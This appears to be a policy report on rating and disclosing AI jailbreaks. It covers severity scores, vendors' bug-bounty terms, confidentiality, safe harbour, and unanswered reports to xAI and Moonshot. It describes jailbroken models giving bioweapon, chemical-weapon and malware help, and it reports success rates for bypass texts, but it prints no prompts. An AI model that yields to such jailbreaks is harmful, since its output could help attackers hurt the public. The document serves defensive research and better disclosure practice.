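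### A baseline that keeps moving

In the Log4Shell example, the moving baseline is an advantage, but it also means that a jailbreak can lose its rating without anybody fixing it. This has become a practical question since the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

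In July, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that produced complete exploits of moderate difficulty would have given attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. By October they could download GLM-5.3 instead, so a reviewer might reasonably cut the capability gain to 1 or 0. A jailbreak would now need to unlock whatever Fable 5 does better than GLM-5.3 to get a high score.

This is a sensible way to decide what Anthropic should fix. If a free model will answer a request, blocking that request mostly inconveniences defenders, and Anthropic loosened its rules on finding vulnerabilities in September. But readers can easily mistake a falling score for falling danger. Hospitals have been more exposed to attack since GLM-5.3's release, even though the rating for a jailbreak of Fable 5 has gone down. The schemes measure how much risk one jailbreak adds, not the total risk.

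The baseline also creates a problem when one jailbreak works on several models. If it unlocks equally capable models from two companies, each company could rate it zero because attackers can get the same help from the other's model. The obvious remedy is to exclude from the baseline any model that needs the same jailbreak, and to compare the affected models as a group with what attackers could get before the jailbreak existed.

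An older scheme treats this situation in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives a jailbreak a score from 0 to 10 that goes up as it affects more vendors:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95. If it affected all five vendors and all ten models, the score would rise to 8.4.

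This formula would suit the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice because they affected many services. But it has no term for what attackers could already do, so it could give a high score to a technique that produces only information found in library books. A coordination centre deciding whom to warn would probably find 0DIN's score more useful, and a vendor deciding how urgently to change its own model would get more from the Forum's.

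The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, which discusses how companies decide that a model has become dangerous, called the choice of baseline an open question in 2025. Recording the date and the models used for comparison with each score would partly solve this. Two reviewers could then tell whether they disagreed about the jailbreak or had just compared it with different tools.

### Harms other than hacking

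Both schemes cover only cybersecurity. A jailbreak that produced instructions for making a biological weapon would get no rating under either, although Fable 5 has separate safeguards for biology. The April 2025 jailbreaks worked for drugs and weapons as well as malware, so a reviewer using either scheme could have rated only the malware.

Hacking is a reasonable place to start. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, so they share some common ground. Reviewers can also test cyber capabilities by running an exploit against a practice system. Nobody can safely check a recipe for a pathogen that way. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skills that a model can't supply, so the question about ease of weaponisation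 would have to change completely for pathogens.

Other schemes cover more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended its evaluation to illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. Each module scores an answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains. The score shows whether the safeguards failed, but not whether the answer would help someone who already had a textbook. A vendor could use scores like these to sort incoming reports and ask specialists to judge the few that look serious.

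### The criticisms of CVSS

Security professionals have complained about CVSS for years, which makes it a questionable model to copy. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the vulnerable machine is connected to the internet.

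In directive BOD 26-04, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws by the response they need. Many security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that an organisation using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs.

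The new schemes avoid part of this criticism, because half of each rating depends on how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak. Neither includes whether people are already using it. Vendors of hosted models could find this out more easily than software companies can, by searching their records for the technique, at least for customers whose conversations they keep. A jailbreak with a moderate score that 500 suspicious accounts appear to be using probably deserves attention before a higher-scoring one that nobody has tried.

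The schemes also leave out where the model is running. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks the severity of an incident depends on consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, not on the technique. The same jailbreak could make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing or let an attacker misuse an agent that controls a company's servers. The vendor can't know every customer's setup, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for itself. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never did so with CVSS.

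## Where a jailbreak can be reported: vendors' policies and bug bounties

Many companies that sell AI products have no channel for reports of any kind, and few of those that have one explicitly accept jailbreak reports. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, mainly those that get a model to help with biological weapons, on condition that the finder keeps them secret.

### How 264 vendors treat AI flaws

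Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists that the market research firm Gartner publishes for corporate buyers, covering nine AI categories. The sample includes companies that develop models, sell applications built on them or provide tools for training them, but not businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, the researchers searched the web, the main bug bounty platforms and a database of the standard files in which websites list security contacts, and then checked the company's own site.

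The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address or something similar. Model developers had the lowest share without a channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some common types.

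| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data through an AI system | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

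Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers, such as model extraction, which threatens a vendor's intellectual property, and prompt injection, which can expose a user's email. A jailbreak usually hurts someone who has no relationship with the vendor. Piao and colleagues compare this to spell-checking, where nobody expects the vendor to stop its software from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

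Of the vendors that gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results couldn't be reproduced, and two said they had no way to patch the problem.

The 27% figure for jailbreaks comes from only 11 policies, so a few more vendors could change it a lot. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still allow such reports. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

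Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- 46 "proactive" vendors specify how people should report AI flaws.
- 115 "silent" vendors accept security reports without addressing AI.
- 103 "restrictive" vendors reject AI reports or have no channel.

The last label is a little misleading, because 96 of those 103 vendors had no reporting channel and only seven had decided to refuse AI reports. A start-up that has never published a security address may just need a reminder, while a company that has considered jailbreak reports and turned them down needs persuading.

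The nine most supportive vendors, classed as "proactive", included Google and Meta, even though both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Eight other vendors, including OpenAI, directed reports of AI problems to a form or email address outside the bug bounty, with no payment.

The researchers also traced how the policies had changed and found that Tripadvisor's was the first to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded the company's AI product. Computer scientists had been asking since 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

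The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known only after ChatGPT's release. Seven companies revised their AI terms in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. Piao and colleagues caution that these comparisons are rough, because their incident data depends heavily on what journalists notice and some vendors may have accepted AI reports under general terms long before changing the wording.

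It can also be hard to tell which vendor to contact. Many AI applications run on another company's model, and someone who jailbreaks a shopping assistant may not know whose model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward jailbreak reports to the model's vendor or disclose which models they use.

### The programmes in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded their programmes since that study. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) gives the terms of its confidential biology bounty, and in March the company launched a public bounty for other safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a confidential bounty, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (Anthropic, 2026), and an open web form, described in *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026). It also runs the HackerOne programme for Fable 5 and a general security bounty, whose policy it last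 revised in May.

The table's entries for the HackerOne programme, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come mainly from Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026). The Microsoft row is based on Piao and colleagues (2025).

| Vendor and channel | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Who may submit | Payment | Confidentiality | Promised response time | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement | None stated | No, the agreement covers all findings |
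| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No, with possible exceptions | Researchers who apply | Possible for exceptions | Not stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal ones for biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None stated | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal ones for biology | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | None stated | Not stated |
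| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Yes, for cybersecurity | Anyone | None | No agreement to sign | Unclear, but Anthropic promised round-the-clock monitoring | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, general bounty | No, but takes reports by email | Anyone not under US sanctions | None for jailbreaks | Silence until Anthropic confirms in writing | Acknowledgement in three business days | Yes, after confirmation |
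| Google | No | Users, through product feedback | None | Unclear | None | Unclear |
| Meta | No | Unclear | None for jailbreaks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI | No, but gives an email address | Anyone | None from the bounty | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear, though it accepts other AI flaws | Unclear for jailbreaks | Pays for some AI flaws | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

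In its general policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three days, but this may not apply to jailbreaks. Anthropic lists jailbreaks as out of scope in the same policy, yet asks people to report them by email. Someone who does so can't be sure which of the policy's other terms apply, including the right to publish.

OpenAI's public bounty accepts reports of prompt injection if an attacker can hijack another person's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that a search engine would find. A report outside the listed categories might still earn a reward if it shows a direct path to user harm and a specific step OpenAI could take to fix it. Such a step may be difficult to identify for a jailbreak, because the fix is often a retrained classifier or model.

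Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's public form, which its help pages listed in March, is a partial exception because anyone can use it to report universal jailbreaks for biological threats. The form isn't meant for narrow jailbreaks or for chemical weapons. The page introducing it also doesn't mention legal protection or explain what happens after someone submits a report.

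The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a panel of outside experts grade companies' safety practices. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. That category evidently covers much more than reporting channels, since Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreak reports.

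### The confidential biology bounties

OpenAI ran its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, and repeated it for GPT-5 that September. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that succeeded using several prompts. Applications for the GPT-5 round were open for three weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent programme with rolling applications, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

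The challenge in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* was to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions, starting from an empty chat and without setting off moderation. The 2025 rounds used ten questions on biology and chemistry. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

A jailbreak has to be more reliable to pass a test with more questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has an independent 80% chance of getting a satisfactory answer to each question. It would get satisfactory answers to all of the questions in about 33% of runs if there were five, and in about 11% if there were ten. An attacker who needs only one of those answers would usually get it on the first try. A jailbreak can therefore fail OpenAI's test and still be dangerous, which may be why OpenAI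 allows smaller awards for partial success.

Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. Accepted participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the same classifiers that ordinary users face, and a set of harmful biological questions to try on it. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers from the model, which it grades with an unpublished internal rubric.

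This access gives participants permission to attack the model, which independent researchers otherwise lack. Anthropic also wants to see whether its monitoring detects them. In two earlier bounties, Anthropic asked researchers to attack safeguards it hadn't yet deployed, so those rounds could find weaknesses before release but gave participants no way to report jailbreaks of the live service.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to discuss the jailbreaks, the test questions, the classifiers, the models or who else took part. Anthropic can use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

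Both programmes now focus on biology. One of Anthropic's earlier bounties also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's 2025 questions included chemistry. Neither company's current terms clearly offer payment for reporting a chemical weapons jailbreak.

### Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5

On 30 June 2026, in the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic also announced a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme "markedly more transparent than usual". Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and can publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. They may also report the jailbreak to any other vendor whose model it affects.

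The programme covers techniques that get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, since it publishes those prompts itself. Its cybersecurity classifiers aren't designed to stop game cheating, web scraping or scams that involve no malware, so reports about these probably wouldn't qualify.

For reports that qualify, the draft severity scale is supposed to determine how urgently Anthropic responds. For the most severe, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic said it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. These commitments would help in an emergency, but they don't include a response time for moderate jailbreaks.

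Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between Anthropic's two programmes has more to do with outside pressure than with risk. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so the company had a strong incentive to show that it could handle reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The timing supports this, but the difference between cybersecurity and biology probably matters too. Security researchers are used to publishing after a fix, and many would refuse to work under a permanent ban on disclosure. In biology, the answers a jailbreak produces may stay dangerous long after the vendor blocks the technique.

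The open programme's main weakness is that it doesn't pay. Someone might spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks and earn nothing from Anthropic, while a criminal might pay well for it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that some people may sell jailbreaks on a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

### Published results

These programmes' terms are much easier to find than their results. SC Media reported that more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming had produced a handful of successful jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June. The safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task in tests where nobody tried to evade them.

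The number of hours doesn't measure how skilled the testers were or how many of them tried the same thing. Despite heavy testing, Amazon's researchers found what Anthropic considered a minor jailbreak within three days of the launch.

When OpenAI announced a higher reward in July 2026, it did not say whether anyone had won the previous one. It may have raised the reward because it was getting too few good submissions, or just because a jailbreak of a newer model was worth more to it. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it checks the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This is useful because retraining can bring back a weakness that an earlier version no longer had. To judge the results, an outsider would still need to know how many old jailbreaks OpenAI tried and how many worked.

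For the open Fable 5 programme, the most informative figures would be the number of reports received, the number Anthropic accepted at each severity level and the median time to a fix. Anthropic could publish all of these without describing any techniques, but the programme's announcements don't commit it to doing so.

### Arguments for and against confidentiality

The main argument for confidentiality is that people can use a jailbreak as soon as somebody publishes it. A person with no technical skill can paste a prompt into a chatbot, whereas many software flaws take expertise to exploit. Keeping the prompt secret gives the vendor time to respond and protects other vendors' models that may have the same weakness.

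Confidentiality also protects the test. If participants could publish the five questions, a vendor might end up with safeguards that block little besides those questions, and would have to write new questions for every round. Publishing details of the classifiers would help attackers even if no jailbreak had worked.

Anthropic's confidentiality agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Bug bounty participants therefore can't reveal, for example, that a vendor took six months to fix a jailbreak or rejected a report they thought was serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements do more for the vendors' reputations than for public safety.

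Their other objection concerns jailbreaks that work on several vendors' models. The agreements are unclear on whether a participant who finds one through Anthropic's bounty is allowed to warn OpenAI. This conflicts with Anthropic's general disclosure policy, in which the company asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company.

Vendors could warn each other about jailbreaks instead. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, but there's little public information about how much they use it. Companies outside the Forum would have to learn of them some other way.

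Anthropic is quicker to disclose flaws it finds in other companies' software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, though a patch can change the date. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a software patch removes a flaw, while a blocked jailbreak may work again after rewording. That's a good reason to withhold the exact prompt for longer than 45 days, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and the vendor blocked it in April.

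Strict agreements may also put off the people vendors most want to attract. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign one to tell a company about its product's flaws, especially when they may not get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, partly because participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their findings. One commenter who knew the field said signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments can't show how many qualified people stayed away, but OpenAI could look for an effect by comparing its applications under different terms.

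Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement, which would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also notify governments and other affected vendors. This seems better than the current terms, since it keeps the dangerous material secret and drops most of the restrictions that only protect the vendor. Some risk would remain, because a skilled attacker can learn where to look even from a general description.

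### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. In the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, it argued that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks might be impossible. It also says such problems take a long time to fix, so it prefers to receive reports through the feedback buttons in its products.

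The first reason makes sense for ordinary security. If a user persuades a chatbot to swear, nobody else sees it and no data leaks. But the reason doesn't hold for a jailbreak that helps someone write malware, because the malware harms other people outside the session.

The argument about fixes is stronger. A bug bounty normally pays for a specific flaw that an engineer can remove, and pays only once, however many people report it. With jailbreaks, a vendor could receive hundreds of variations on one weakness and have to decide which were new. In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined, OpenAI similarly argued that model problems aren't "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It has since made its biology bounty permanent, so it evidently thinks at least some jailbreak reports are worth paying for.

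Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier in 18 days. Google could still be right that the underlying problem will take years to solve, but a vendor needs to hear about new jailbreaks in the meantime, and Google's feedback buttons don't let users explain a method.

Google could limit the extra work by accepting only universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It already has a separate reward programme for abuse of its products, so it wouldn't have to put jailbreak reports in the same queue as reports of ordinary security flaws.

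### Safe harbour

Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks the vendor's usage policy, and the terms of service may also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. A researcher who runs a few thousand test prompts from a script could break both sets of rules. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of these terms can deter people from looking for serious flaws. Their employer, HackerOne, sells bounty programmes and so has a commercial interest in more of this research, but independent researchers have raised the same concern.

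Safe harbour clauses are meant to protect researchers from legal action over their testing. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI have such a clause, compared with 18% of the others. These figures probably overstate the protection for jailbreak research, because a clause normally covers only testing that follows the policy, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

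Anthropic's general policy promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, provided that Anthropic decides the person acted in good faith. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but Anthropic invites people to report them by email, so a researcher and Anthropic could disagree about whether the promise applies. The promise also doesn't cover account bans, which are probably a more realistic danger for many researchers than legal action. There seems to be no well-known case of a vendor suing somebody for reporting a jailbreak.

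A vendor also can't promise that prosecutors won't charge a tester. Cohen and Sherrets say HackerOne has urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research, and has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions. Even with both changes, vendors would still need to stop banning honest testers. Anthropic does something close to this in its biology bounty, where it gives participants separate access for authorised attacks. It could offer similar access to people who register for the open programme.

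### Fear of liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that vendors may have a legal reason to ignore reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A record that the company knew about a jailbreak, agreed it was serious and left it working for three months would help prove that.

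They cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, as evidence that liability worries vendors. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and later withdrew its support after public criticism, while Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. OpenAI's initial support shows that at least one vendor wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that any vendor left a report unanswered for that reason.

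Ignoring a report is also legally risky. The finder keeps a copy of the email, and an automatic reply can prove that it arrived. A court might judge a company more harshly for never reading a warning than for investigating and making a reasonable mistake. The theory also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a lot to lose in court, invite more jailbreak reports than most of their competitors do. Their non-disclosure agreements keep the findings from the public, but a court could order the companies to hand over their records.

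A company that doesn't answer may just have too few staff, or nobody assigned to read the inbox. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which fits any of these explanations. One test of whether fear of liability keeps vendors silent would be whether they acknowledge more reports after a law protects those that investigate promptly. Lawmakers could also weaken the incentive to stay silent by barring plaintiffs from using a vendor's acknowledgement of a report as evidence of negligence, while still letting them use a failure to act on it.

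## Unanswered and withheld reports: Grok, Kimi and a claimed universal jailbreak

No person ever answered Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI, then called xAI. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, wrote to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI about its Kimi models and heard back only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator reportedly announced that he had a jailbreak for all the leading models and was keeping it to himself.

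### The report to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the address that its bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including partly redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He had received only an automated response by 3 August 2026, when he and Gleave published their essay.

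xAI doesn't appear to have given its own account. An automated reply shows that the email arrived, but not that anybody read it. It also doesn't rule out a quiet fix, because someone could have passed the screenshots to the engineers without writing back. Barton-Cooper had the prompt and could have rerun it every few weeks to find out, but the essay gives no results of this kind. FAR.AI's 2026 estimate that it cost about $58 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 suggests that the company's safeguards stayed weak, whatever it did about this report.

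Redacting the evidence was sensible, since Barton-Cooper couldn't know who would open the email, but it gave xAI less to check. A secure form run by a named team would let finders send the full material. This is one reason an email address alone is a poor channel for the most dangerous reports.

Researchers with contacts inside the companies have somewhat more success in getting attention for their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get that attention. Gleave says that vendors listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

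### Mindgard's report to Moonshot

Mindgard found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, the models gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would also give unrequested recommendations on other harmful topics.

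| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 27 July | Mindgard first emails Moonshot. Moonshot is also due to have published K3's weights by this date |
| About 3 August | Mindgard sends a follow-up |
| By 7 August | K3's weights are public |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its findings |
| September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard |
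| 30 September | Press reports say that Moonshot is conducting an internal review |
| October | Moonshot announces a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 9 November | FAR.AI reports a way past K3.1 Pro's safeguards |

Mindgard waited 47 days after its first email before publishing its blog post, slightly longer than the 45 days CERT/CC usually allows. It's unclear whether Moonshot made contact before or after the post. The account of the unanswered emails comes from Mindgard, which sells security testing and benefits from the publicity, but Moonshot doesn't appear to have disputed it.

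Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard. In an email to Mindgard, it said that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. A high refusal rate would not refute the report, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when someone uses a jailbreak.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI, 2026) later measured this gap. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the same short piece of text was used each time. A vendor that tested only direct requests would see a refusal rate of 99.7% and might reasonably think its safeguards were working. Moonshot hasn't said what its own tests covered. The useful figure would have been the refusal rate when its staff used Mindgard's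 technique on the two models in the report.

We also don't know how dangerous the answers were. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers didn't establish whether the advice would work. A biologist would have to check it. If it contained serious errors or only repeated textbook material, the safeguard would still have failed, but the jailbreak would have given an attacker little help.

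Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let attackers run code on the computers behind the model and connect to the internet, and so use the service as a base for cyberattacks. This should have been the easiest part of the report to address, because Moonshot could restrict what those computers can reach without changing the model, much as OpenAI repaired the conventional flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day.

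### What a fix for Kimi can reach

Kimi's models are open-weight, so what Moonshot could do about Mindgard's report depends on who is running the model.

| Who runs the copy | What Moonshot can do | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Retrain the model, add a safety classifier, search its records, ban accounts | Nothing |
| Another hosting company | Warn the company and offer corrected weights or a classifier | The company has to install them |
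| A business using its own servers | The same, if Moonshot knows about the business | The business has to install them |
| An attacker with a private copy | Nothing | Someone outside Moonshot has to detect the misuse |

The second and third rows matter because K2.6 is too big for most people to run at home. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page lists its size as a trillion parameters and names four Dell server configurations that can run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 500 gigabytes of memory. Many people who use a Kimi model outside Moonshot's service probably do so through a hosting company, so warning a fairly small number of hosts could protect against a lot of casual misuse. Warning hosts wouldn't stop a group that could afford to rent servers and run the model itself.

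One such host, Doubleword, retired K2.6 on 30 October 2026 and stopped accepting requests for it, according to its *Kimi K2.6* page, which doesn't give a reason. This removed the jailbroken model from Doubleword's service more completely than any patch could have. But Doubleword recommended GLM-5.3 as the replacement and Kimi K3 as the upgrade within the Kimi family. Simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in Anthropic's tests, and K3 Swarm was the other model that Mindgard had jailbroken. Customers who followed this advice may have been no better protected than before.

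The timing also limited what Moonshot could do about K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the release date and 27 July as the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Moonshot therefore had up to 11 days to change the model before anyone downloaded it, and Mindgard's first email arrived on the last of those days. By 7 August, when Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) described K3 as open-weight and public, Moonshot could no longer fix every copy and still hadn't replied to Mindgard.

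A vendor that releases a hosted version before the weights could invite jailbreak reports in between, assign staff to read them, and postpone the weights if someone reported something serious. Eleven days is long enough to confirm a report and decide to wait, though it is short for retraining a model. Anthropic took 18 days to produce a new classifier for Fable 5.

### Whether Moonshot fixed anything

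There is no public evidence that Moonshot fixed the jailbreak in K2.6 or K3 Swarm. Moonshot announced a review, but neither company appears to have published the outcome or a retest. Moonshot could have fixed its own service without announcing it, but anyone trying to detect the change would have needed results from before September.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material used to train its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Nobody had independently verified the results.

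Teaching a model to refuse leaves the underlying ability in place, so a jailbreak can recover it. If the model never learned the ability properly, a jailbreak has less to recover, and people who download the weights can't restore it just by removing a filter. They could try to teach the model the missing material, but that takes data and effort. Limiting what the model learns is probably the most durable option available to an open-weight vendor.

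The measured effect was modest, though. K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor, so jailbreaking it might help a hacker more than jailbreaking the old model. The filtering also covered only cybersecurity, whereas the most alarming answers in Mindgard's report were about biological weapons. Moonshot presented the change as a response to the risk of releasing weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability, and didn't link the change to Mindgard.

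In FAR.AI's November test, its short text worked for chemical, biological and cyber threats. Moonshot's earlier review hadn't made the newer model hard to jailbreak. This doesn't show that Moonshot ignored Mindgard's report, because Struppek and colleagues may have used a different technique. Moonshot had planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, five days before FAR.AI's post. If it kept to that plan, a fix made after the post could again reach only some of the copies. It isn't known whether FAR.AI warned Moonshot before posting.

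### Why a journalist's question got a reply

Moonshot didn't answer two emails from a security company, but got in touch after the BBC approached it. It may have feared bad publicity. Another possible explanation is that companies have staff to answer journalists, while an email about a jailbreak may go to an address that nobody checks. A reporter's question also comes with a deadline and will appear in the story whether or not the company replies.

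These explanations call for different remedies. If Moonshot read the emails and chose to ignore them, it needed a stronger incentive to respond, such as a publication date. If the emails went astray, a monitored reporting address might have been enough. Knowing when someone at Moonshot first opened Mindgard's email would help distinguish between the two, but that date is not public.

Press attention is an unreliable way to get jailbreaks fixed. Journalists have limited space and tend to choose striking stories. They would readily cover a Chinese model that discusses biological weapons, even if nobody has checked the advice, but might pass over a dull technique that reliably produces working malware. The BBC is also more likely to be interested in an established company than in an independent researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised SpaceXAI by name in their essay, and no public response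 seems to have followed.

A vendor's reply also falls far short of a fix. In response to the BBC's question, Moonshot talked to Mindgard and announced a review. Journalists rarely ask about the results of such a review months later, so a vendor can relieve most of the pressure with a statement.

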